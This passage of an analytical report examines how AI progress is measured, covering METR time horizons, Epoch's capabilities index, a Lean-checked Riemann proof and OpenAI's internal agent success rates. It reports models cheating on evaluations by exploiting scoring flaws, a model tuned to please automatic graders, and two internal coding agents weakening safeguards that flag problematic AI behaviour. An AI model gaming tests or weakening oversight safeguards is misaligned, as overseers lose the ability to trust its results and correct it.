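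The 50% horizon has nonetheless grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, put it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. It reached 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

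The strongest models could already do nearly everything in METR's suite when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new suite on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and models still did worse than people on those that needed judgment. On the other tasks, the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows 10-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

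That was faster than some specialists had expected. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of its exceeding about 40 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If November's figure of a working week is a 50% figure like the earlier ones, it is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though the tasks have changed since then.

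### How firm the long end is

Cotra herself did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. METR's suite then had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had estimated rather than measured the human time for many of the long ones. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time. To find where a model's success rate drops to one half, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and few were left, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee reported that METR's staff urged people not to rely too heavily on the latest figures.

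Cheating makes this worse. A model cheats when it gets a success recorded without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answers or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026 METR estimated 11.3 hours or over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how those runs were marked. Marking a run as a success instead of a failure raises the curve at that task's length. The suite has few long tasks, so if a model cheats on many of them and the tester counts those runs as successes, hardly any failures remain to bring the curve down, and it crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite. The higher estimate is 24 times the lower one, a difference equal to more than 16 months of progress at a doubling every 3.6 months.

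The human times can also be disputed. Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that METR had timed a very small and biased sample of people. The technology writer Ramez Naam wrote in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and that someone who already knows the field can often finish much sooner, by some estimates in a tenth of the time.

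This casts much more doubt on the length of the horizon than on its growth rate. If every human time were ten times too long, every model's horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the times for short and long tasks were off by different factors, which is possible because the long ones rely more on estimates.

The statistician William Fithian found a different flaw in the scale. His paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and drops the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps.

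This correction seems to strengthen the recent trend. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40 in 21 months, which covers almost exactly the easy stretch. In the next 14 months it rose from 40 minutes to about 12 hours, a range where each step is harder. Even allowing for the wide interval around Opus 4.6, progress on Fithian's scale looks faster after 2024 than before.

### One score from many tests

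Epoch AI designed its capabilities index, the ECI, to remain useful after models saturate any one benchmark. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can place two models on one scale even if they have few tests in common. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. Fable 5.2 still leads on a rival index by the firm Artificial Analysis, but only at its most expensive setting.

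Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). People convert these points into task lengths to interpret them. Among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon, according to Naam. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months, close to METR's new figure.

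This agreement shows less than it seems to, because the index and the horizon are both based mostly on tasks that a program can mark. When METR examined Anthropic's data this autumn, it similarly warned that the AECI, the company's version of the index, covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

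Points on the index, like IQ points, may not mark equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, accepts that benchmarks rank models roughly correctly, but a steady gain of 14 points a year could mean that progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down. Task lengths are easier to picture, but judging by Fithian's evidence, equal increases in length aren't equal steps in ability either.

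### Proofs that nobody had

Open problems in mathematics avoid some of these difficulties because they have no known answer that could leak into a model's training data, and no human result limits how high a model can score.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released with Claude's help passed an unusually thorough check. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. A mistranslated or weakened version could be easy to prove. Alpöge's proof used a statement that other people had already written. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, contained a formal version of the hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's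 theorem was exactly that version.

Dozens of people also compiled the code without errors. Several separate checkers then accepted the logic, including two that have been formally proven never to accept false logic. The volunteers ran these checks on an exported copy that contained no code that could run, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed a broader result that covers Dirichlet L-functions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

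The proof is correct, as far as anyone can establish by these means, but mathematicians do not yet understand it. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, told reporters that no human fully does, according to IBTimes Australia. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance". The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers a prize, so the lack of a decision by early December is not evidence against the result. Mathematicians may understand the proof sooner than its original length suggested, because Anthropic has used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*.

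Claude's share of the proof is less certain than the proof's correctness, because the evidence for it is Alpöge's own account. He says he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers, and Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations. According to his note, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes, Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and "far outpaced" him near the end. He admitted that his summary of Claude's part might make no sense. On this account, a very good mathematician chose the approach and the model did much of what followed, including steps he could not have checked alone.

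Other claims from the autumn have a more mixed standing. In September OpenAI claimed that its agents had resolved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers showing that certain fluid equations do break down under a smooth force. A public quarrel about credit followed.

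In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model behind that claim. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. A manuscript with a Lean proof can be as well established as the Riemann result once somebody has checked that the statement proved in Lean matches the result named in the title, while the others still need a referee. The model's success rate can't be calculated from the manuscripts alone, because they don't show how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

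The Riemann proof is strong evidence of speed because it came much earlier than well-informed people expected. Some forecasters had expected a solution in 2035. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that humans and AI together might solve the problem by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

### Practice for the test

Critics attribute much of this to how models are trained and tested. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on many problems and is rewarded for each success. This works best where a program can mark the answer, and testers prefer the same problems for the same reason. Scores would then rise fastest on the kinds of problems that models practise on. Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. Witkin quotes METR's own researchers, who listed further differences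 between their original tasks and real ones. The model worked alone, rarely had to conserve scarce resources, and seldom faced consequences for a mistake.

Before reinforcement learning, a developer trains a base model to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, without using any task or marking scheme. OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time, and Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training, much as the critics would expect.

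Since then the base models have improved again, with a large step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Practice on marked problems can't explain that step, because predicting text of every kind isn't practice for a mathematics test. But the evidence is thin, because OpenAI had little unseen text to measure on and changes in how a model splits up text can shift the figure. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

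The Riemann proof rules out the narrower objection that Claude copied its answer, because there was no existing proof to memorise. But Claude may well have practised on thousands of other proofs, so the result doesn't show how narrow the skill is. GPT-6.2 Astra looks uneven in a similar way. Mowshowitz judges that it solves extremely hard problems, struggles to work out what its user wants, and is very good at producing what an automatic grader will like. Heavy practice on marked problems could produce that pattern, though it may have other causes.

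### What the scores say about superintelligence

A time horizon, however long, cannot show that a system surpasses the best humans. It measures tasks by how long a skilled person takes to finish them, and a model at its 50% horizon fails half of the tasks that this person would finish. The horizon can show how much work people may soon hand over without supervising each step. Solving an open mathematics problem is a different kind of test, because every mathematician who tried the problem had failed. In at least one part of mathematics, a specialist working with Claude has done what the best humans could not do alone.

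Low scores are more informative than high ones about Musk's claim that superintelligence is already here. Almost any very strong system could reach 98% on a set of mathematics problems, even one with large gaps elsewhere. But a system far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work should not need its maker's own memory tools to master small games that people solve without help. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim unless some unreleased system is much better.

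For the claim that superintelligence is near, the trend matters more than any single score. If the 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 months from a 40-hour working week, it would reach a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. Cotra suggests that agents might not need to get that far. People divide a year-long software project into pieces of a few weeks, so agents that could consistently finish 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some of them managing the others. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding of the whole project that no list of tasks captures.

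Requiring agents to succeed "consistently" also pushes the date back. If the 80% horizon stays at about a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.5, it will reach 80 hours only when the 50% horizon is around 850 hours. On the same trend, that would take about 16 months. Even then, the agents would be doing the work of a team of skilled programmers on well-specified projects.

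## Tests of ambiguous work

The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April 2026 that METR's time horizon, like most benchmarks, relies on tasks that are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". Few jobs begin that way, so somebody usually has to turn a vague request into such a task first. A superintelligence would have to be good at that too.

### What makes a task ambiguous

Suppose a shop has a file of last year's sales. Listing the 100 customers who spent the most after refunds, in descending order, is a clear task, and a program can mark the answer at once. An ambiguous task would be to find out which customers the shop should look after better.

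That task uses the same file and perhaps less arithmetic, but the owner hasn't said whether the goal is more profit or fewer complaints. The file doesn't show which customers are thinking of going to a rival. The owner may want both to please the big buyers and to spend less on service, and those aims conflict. Two good managers would choose different customers, and they have no agreed standard for deciding who is right. The shop also won't know whether the list was any good until those customers have stayed or left.

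Any one of these is enough to make a task ambiguous. The task's owner can often explain an unstated goal or supply missing information, and can decide between conflicting aims. But asking the owner doesn't help much when nobody agrees on what a good answer looks like, or when nobody will know for a year whether the answer was good.

Ambiguity is different from difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis was extremely hard but perfectly clear. So are the tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR in which an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. The agent can answer any question about what the copy should do by checking what the original does.

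The same report found agents significantly weaker where they needed strategic judgment, stealth or a sense of what an adversary would do. METR based this partly on eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. An agent trying to break in unnoticed has to guess what the defenders will look for, which can't be spelled out in its instructions. METR's researchers had expected something like this. In the list that Witkin quotes, they wrote that automatic scoring leaves less room for value judgments, and that competing or coordinating with other agents would probably make tasks harder.

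### METR's judgment tasks

METR's report of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that test judgment directly. Newsroom America, which summarised MIT Technology Review's account, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring and foresee how a model might cheat. The designer may not learn whether the evaluation works until people have used it for some time. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

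METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America doesn't explain where the bar lies, though both judgments can be true if a design can be competent without being useful. METR's ratings are the better guide to progress, because designs can improve without any becoming useful. The absence of useful designs shows how little practical value they had for METR.

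How much a score of zero counts against a model depends on how often people succeed at the same task. In a hypothetical test, a model submits ten designs and METR's staff find none of them useful. If the staff would find half of a human colleague's designs useful, a model as good as that colleague would score zero only about 0.1% of the time. If they would find only 5% of the colleague's designs useful, an equally good model would score zero about 60% of the time.

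A human baseline also matters because experts disagree with each other. Suppose two philosophers score the same arguments, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. If each score is the argument's true quality plus an independent error of the same typical size, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with either philosopher. A model that reached 0.6 with each philosopher would agree with them more than they agree with each other, even though 0.6 might look mediocre. METR compared its models with people on the philosophical arguments, and the models did worse, so disagreement among experts probably doesn't explain the whole result.

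Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Two tasks, both chosen for their relevance to AI research, provide little evidence of how models would handle a difficult client or a hospital rota.

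### When people judge the finished work

Another way to test ambiguous work is to give agents a real job and ask the kind of person who would normally receive the result whether it is good enough. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a small trial in which an agent attempted real software tasks. Its code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. Reviewers care about things that test cases seldom cover, such as whether the next programmer can understand the code. Both results are for the same code, so the gap came entirely from the standard of success. However, that agent is more than a year old, and coding is among the skills that have improved fastest since.

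A judge can find more to object to in research. Suppose agents received the questions behind two unpublished papers and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Those authors would know the questions better than anyone, but they would already have chosen how to answer them and might judge a different approach harshly.

Researchers often disagree about what counts as good research. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of those papers, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. The authors might also reject a human team's work on the same two questions, so two rejections out of two would be weak evidence about how often agents fail. The authors' reasons would be more informative, because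 they could show whether the agents had carried out a study badly or had chosen the wrong study.

The largest test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as product designs, animations and data analyses. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At the launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still described AI as failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were released after that, so the success rate could now be much higher.

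Not all of those failures came from ambiguity. At the launch, many agents handed in damaged or incomplete files, which no client would accept under any reading of the brief. The index tests whether an agent can meet an unwritten standard of quality, as well as a range of practical skills. It leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so it can't test whether an agent would ask a sensible question before starting.

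### GPT-6.2 Astra and the user's intention

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is an unusually clear example of a model that is better at solving problems than at working out which problem to solve. Mowshowitz described it as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, and it often did more than he had asked for. Every, a firm that tests new models on its own writing, design and coding, complained that Astra stopped too soon when asked to build a complete product. Both faults are errors about where the job ends, which the user has seldom spelled out.

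Nobody on Every's team of 30 loved the model, and most of the feedback Mowshowitz collected was negative. Some people working on hard problems were delighted, though. One said that Astra had finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Opus 5.5. Another thought it was as intelligent as the leading Claude models at coding but had worse judgment, and used it for most things except open-ended design. Altman said that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models nice to work with.

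These are opinions from people who chose to post them, and some had grown used to another company's model. Nobody compared the models blind on the same vague requests. But fans and critics describe a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the critics simply disliked something new.

Several users worked around the problem by telling a Claude model what they wanted and having it pass well-defined pieces of the job to Astra. Claude then had to interpret the ambiguous request. If Claude does this noticeably better, Astra's trouble with intentions is at least partly a result of how OpenAI trained it, and not something all language models share to the same degree. Mowshowitz reached a similar practical conclusion in December, writing in *AI #197* that Astra had taken steps back on many forms of usefulness and that he was still mostly using Opus 5.5.

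Some test results suggest otherwise. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment measure of GDPx, a benchmark that includes healthcare and insurance tasks. The previous best was 9.3%, about a quarter of that. Much of the gain came from Astra asking for permission before acting and not leaking personal data. Asking for permission is different from asking for clarification, but both require the model to detect that its instructions don't settle what it should do.

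Astra also came top on TasteVal, a test of "research taste", the sense of which experiments are worth doing. An OpenAI employee took the result to mean that taste won't hold back recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz was more doubtful, because he thought the test might be more about how to design an experiment and that some of the answers might have leaked into the model's training. If he is right about what the test measures, TasteVal mostly leaves out the choice of which question to study.

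### Why clear rewards matter

The usual explanation for this is that reinforcement learning works best with a clear reward, such as one based on a program's check of a proof. According to Newsroom America, the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If it takes two years to find out whether the direction was good, the developer will have replaced the model several times by then.

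Developers can use a judge instead, either a person or another AI model that predicts what people would say. The judge will make mistakes, and it matters a great deal what sort of mistakes they are. Suppose the judge gives the right verdict with probability *q* and its errors are random. A real difference in success between two ways of working then appears smaller by a factor of 2*q* − 1, so the developer needs roughly

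1 ÷ (2*q* − 1)²

times as many marked attempts to detect it. A judge who is right 75% of the time requires four times as many attempts as a perfect one, and a judge who is right 60% of the time requires 25 times as many. That is expensive, but a rich company can pay for it.

More data doesn't help if the judge keeps making the same mistake. If it gives high scores to long, confident reports whether or not they are correct, more training will make the model better at writing such reports. This may be how Astra became good at getting high scores from automatic graders.

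An agent could also practise on millions of clear tasks without learning when to ask questions. When the instructions are complete, a question never improves the result, and there is usually nobody to answer it. In ambiguous work, asking can save time. Suppose an agent is 70% sure what its user wants, a wrong guess wastes an hour of the user's time, and answering a question takes five minutes. Guessing would waste 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. It should guess only if it is more than about 92% sure, since an 8% chance of wasting an hour averages out to about five minutes.

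### A lasting limit or a lag

The weakness on ambiguous work may come from something basic in how language models learn. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. The essay also describes a 2025 study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The small ones still count, but every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added. The models could do the sums but were poor at deciding which facts mattered, which is much of what an ambiguous task requires. If such weaknesses persist however much models practise, developers would have to train them separately for each kind of judgment,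 and nobody can write a marking scheme for every kind.

On the other reading, models are just slower to acquire judgment than other skills. Developers started with work that was easy to grade, and they are now building better graders and collecting more examples of expert judgment. The kiwi study fits this reading too, because today's models are far stronger than the ones Apple's researchers tested.

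Only a trend over successive models can distinguish a lag on ambiguous tasks from a lasting limit. Suppose agents can handle clear tasks ten times as long as the ambiguous ones they can handle. If both lengths double every 3.6 months, ambiguous tasks stay 12 months behind. If the length of the ambiguous tasks doubles only every seven months, the gap grows from tenfold to more than ninetyfold in two years, but agents also become able to handle ambiguous tasks almost 11 times as long as before. A widening gap is therefore compatible with rapid progress. If there were a lasting limit, the length of ambiguous tasks that agents can handle would level off.

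METR's ratings for evaluation design rose within a year, which suggests that models had not reached a limit in 2025. But the scale is coarse, and two data points are too few to show whether improvement is about to slow. Early scores on the Remote Labor Index can't show this either, because they started so close to zero. MIT FutureTech cites METR's work as evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, but it also announces MIT research that challenges this view.

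How quickly the success rate rises depends on how steeply success falls with difficulty. METR's figures for Opus 4.5 implied a shallow curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. Going from a 5% success rate (odds of 1 to 19) to 50% (even odds) would then take a little over seven doublings, or about 26 months at 3.6 months per doubling. This estimate assumes that freelance projects behave like METR's software tasks, which nobody has shown.

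By several accounts, GPT-6.2 Astra became better at hard problems but worse at understanding requests. This is the best evidence against the view that judgment follows a model's other abilities with a delay. It suggests that judgment won't improve unless developers work on it deliberately. It doesn't establish a lasting limit, because OpenAI may be able to reverse the decline in the next version.

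Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Expert time is expensive, and experts may raise their standards as models improve. A better test would have reviewers score designs by old models, new models and people together, without telling them which is which. The scores for the old models' designs would show whether standards had changed, and those for the human designs would provide a baseline.

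These results count heavily against Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived. A superintelligent system should have produced at least some evaluations that METR's researchers wanted to use, unless its owner has kept it from them. The results count much less against the claim that superintelligence is near, partly because people can supply the judgment while agents do the rest. If choosing questions and judging results takes a tenth of the time in a research project and gets no faster, agents could still make the project up to ten times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The limit may be lower in practice, because faster agents also produce more results for people to judge.

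## Records of agents at work inside AI companies

At OpenAI, people and agents already divide research in roughly this way, and the agents' share is growing. OpenAI has published two reports on how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them, and Google has published a similar chart. These records cover real requests, including ones with vague instructions or broken tools, so they can show how much of the progress on benchmarks carries over to everyday work.

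### How OpenAI counts success

The first report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on 6 September. OpenAI grouped its researchers' requests to AI agents by how long a person would probably need for them, and used an AI agent to judge whether each one had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would probably take a person four to eight hours.

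OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, of 18 November, gives the share of tasks that agents finished on their own. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) pointed out, so the new figures don't continue September's series.

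Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to watch a training run for problems, but at only 35% of requests to launch one. They succeeded at 25% of requests to write inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments where models are trained and tested. In broader categories, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

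Agents did far better at communication than at serving code, even though a program can test serving code by running it and can't test a message to a colleague that way. This doesn't fit well with the idea that agents do best where a program can check the result. Messages may be easier to write. The classifier may also accept a plausible message more readily than code that has to work.

### What the counts miss

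In September OpenAI left out every task whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose the classifier reaches a verdict on 100 tasks, marks 46 of them as successes, and can't classify another 50. The published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. Vague requests are probably the hardest to classify, so the published rates may mostly describe clearer requests. OpenAI also dropped any point on its chart that came from fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which reduces noise but removes rare kinds of task.

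Some failures are found only later. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them in October, because a sign error had undermined an argument that other work depended on, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). A classifier that judged those manuscripts on the day they were released could easily have passed them. Success rates also don't measure side effects. EconoTimes noted that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards that the company uses to flag problematic AI behaviour.

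Other features of the count make agents look less capable than they are. A researcher may step in because she is in a hurry or has changed her mind, and the task then doesn't count as one the agent finished alone, even if it would have. METR's tests don't have this problem, because nobody interrupts the model.

The records also contain little evidence about the most ambiguous work, because researchers seldom delegate it. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. The pretraining researchers, who work on the first stage of a model's training, credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher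 had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

OpenAI's best-known claim about these agents came in September, when it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If the odds of success keep falling with task length as they do between October's two figures, an agent would finish only about one in six three-day tasks by itself. The claim can still be true, because OpenAI didn't say the system usually succeeds alone, human direction helps, and well-defined tasks are easier than the average request.

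### Why researchers use agents that often fail

OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use these agents heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices outside developers pay, up from $1,500 in September. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer combined with a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 staff that posed a hypothetical choice, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's people to keep the agents for three months. Respondents did not have to name the colleagues who would leave.

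An agent can save a researcher time even if it fails about half the time. Suppose a task takes her three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and she does the rest herself, the average task takes her 20 + 0.54 × 180 = 117 minutes, about a third less than three hours. But if checking takes 90 minutes, the average rises to 187 minutes, and she would be quicker without the agent.

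So the agents' value depends on how easy their mistakes are to find. OpenAI's interviewees complained of "AI slop", poor work that needs close review, and TechRadar mentions assignments that looked finished but needed substantial correction. Checking such work may take up most of the time the agent saves.

The hours that agents spend running don't measure their usefulness either. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. When OpenAI published a similar figure in September, Jungco (2026) warned in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that it measured runtime and didn't show a matching increase in research. An agent that makes no progress all night adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time. Judging whether research as a whole has become faster requires evidence about the models it produces.

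### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Ramez Naam thinks these records discredit popular forecasts about AI. In September he made a sceptic's case about recursive self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). Two months later, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimated the 80% time horizon of agents in actual use at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, using data Google released with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

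For comparison, he converted the same models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into 80% horizons on METR's tasks, counting every five points as a doubling of the horizon. This gave horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times as long as Google's.

Other forecasts are further off. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimates real task lengths more than 100-fold by Naam's count. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest models can complete 30- to 40-hour tasks by themselves.

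Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

He doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and he accepts that the benchmarks may be accurate for what they measure. He also acknowledges that METR and the scenario's writers expected some difference between benchmark times and real ones. But the gap is much larger than the tenfold advantage an expert may have over METR's generally skilled programmers. The disagreement is about why the gap exists and whether it will close.

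### A rough check from two points

OpenAI's October figures allow a rough check of the 16-minute figure. The calculation below is the author's, not OpenAI's or Naam's, and uses only two data points.

On METR's curve, each doubling of a task's length lowers the odds of success by the same factor, so the natural midpoint of a length band is the geometric one. This is √(2 × 4), or 2.8 hours, for tasks of two to four hours, and 5.7 hours for tasks of four to eight hours. The success rates of 46% and 35% in these bands correspond to odds of 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the length multiplies the odds by about 0.63. The same curve gives a 50% horizon (odds of 1) of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon (odds of 4) of about 16 minutes.

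The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly a coincidence. He raised his figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, whereas the calculation uses OpenAI's raw rates. A curve through all the length bands in OpenAI's charts could also differ from one through two points.

Impossible requests affect these estimates a lot. If 10% of the requests in each band were impossible, or too ambiguous for anyone to get right, even a perfect agent would score only 90%. Dividing the measured rates by 0.9 therefore gives the success rates on the other requests. October's 46% and 35% become 51% and 39%. The 50% horizon rises to about 3 hours, and the 80% horizon to about 26 minutes. If 10% is a fair guess, the figure to compare with Naam's adjusted 16 minutes is closer to 26 minutes than to 16.

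The same calculation with March's rates gives a growth rate:

| Share of impossible requests | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 1 hour to 3 hours | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 1.2 to 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

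At the 50% success level, agents at OpenAI improved almost as fast as benchmarks suggest, since METR's newest trend has a doubling time of 3.6 months and the index implies about 4.3 months. At the 80% level, they improved much more slowly, unless many requests were impossible. Naam's claim that the gap is widening therefore mainly concerns reliability.

The 80% figures are also far less certain. Both measured bands lie well above 16 minutes, so the calculation extends the curve more than three doublings below the shorter band. If agents had finished 12% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the March horizon would be 17 minutes, and all the growth since then would disappear. A lower success rate on long tasks makes the curve steeper, which perversely lengthens the 80% horizon. Data from shorter tasks would help correct this, and if Naam used them, his estimate of the trend is more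 certain than the one in the table, though it would still depend on only four months of work.

Classifier mistakes have a similar effect to impossible requests. If the classifier marks 10% of successes as failures and 10% of failures as successes, an agent has to succeed 87.5% of the time to score 80%. Near 50%, the two kinds of error mostly cancel out.

### Whose hours, and whose choice of tasks

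A person's speed depends on how well they know the code. An engineer who wrote OpenAI's serving software might fix a fault in 20 minutes, while a good programmer from outside would spend the morning finding the right file. METR's times are closer to the outsider's. If OpenAI's estimates assume an insider, a task that OpenAI estimates at 20 minutes could count as a three-hour task at METR.

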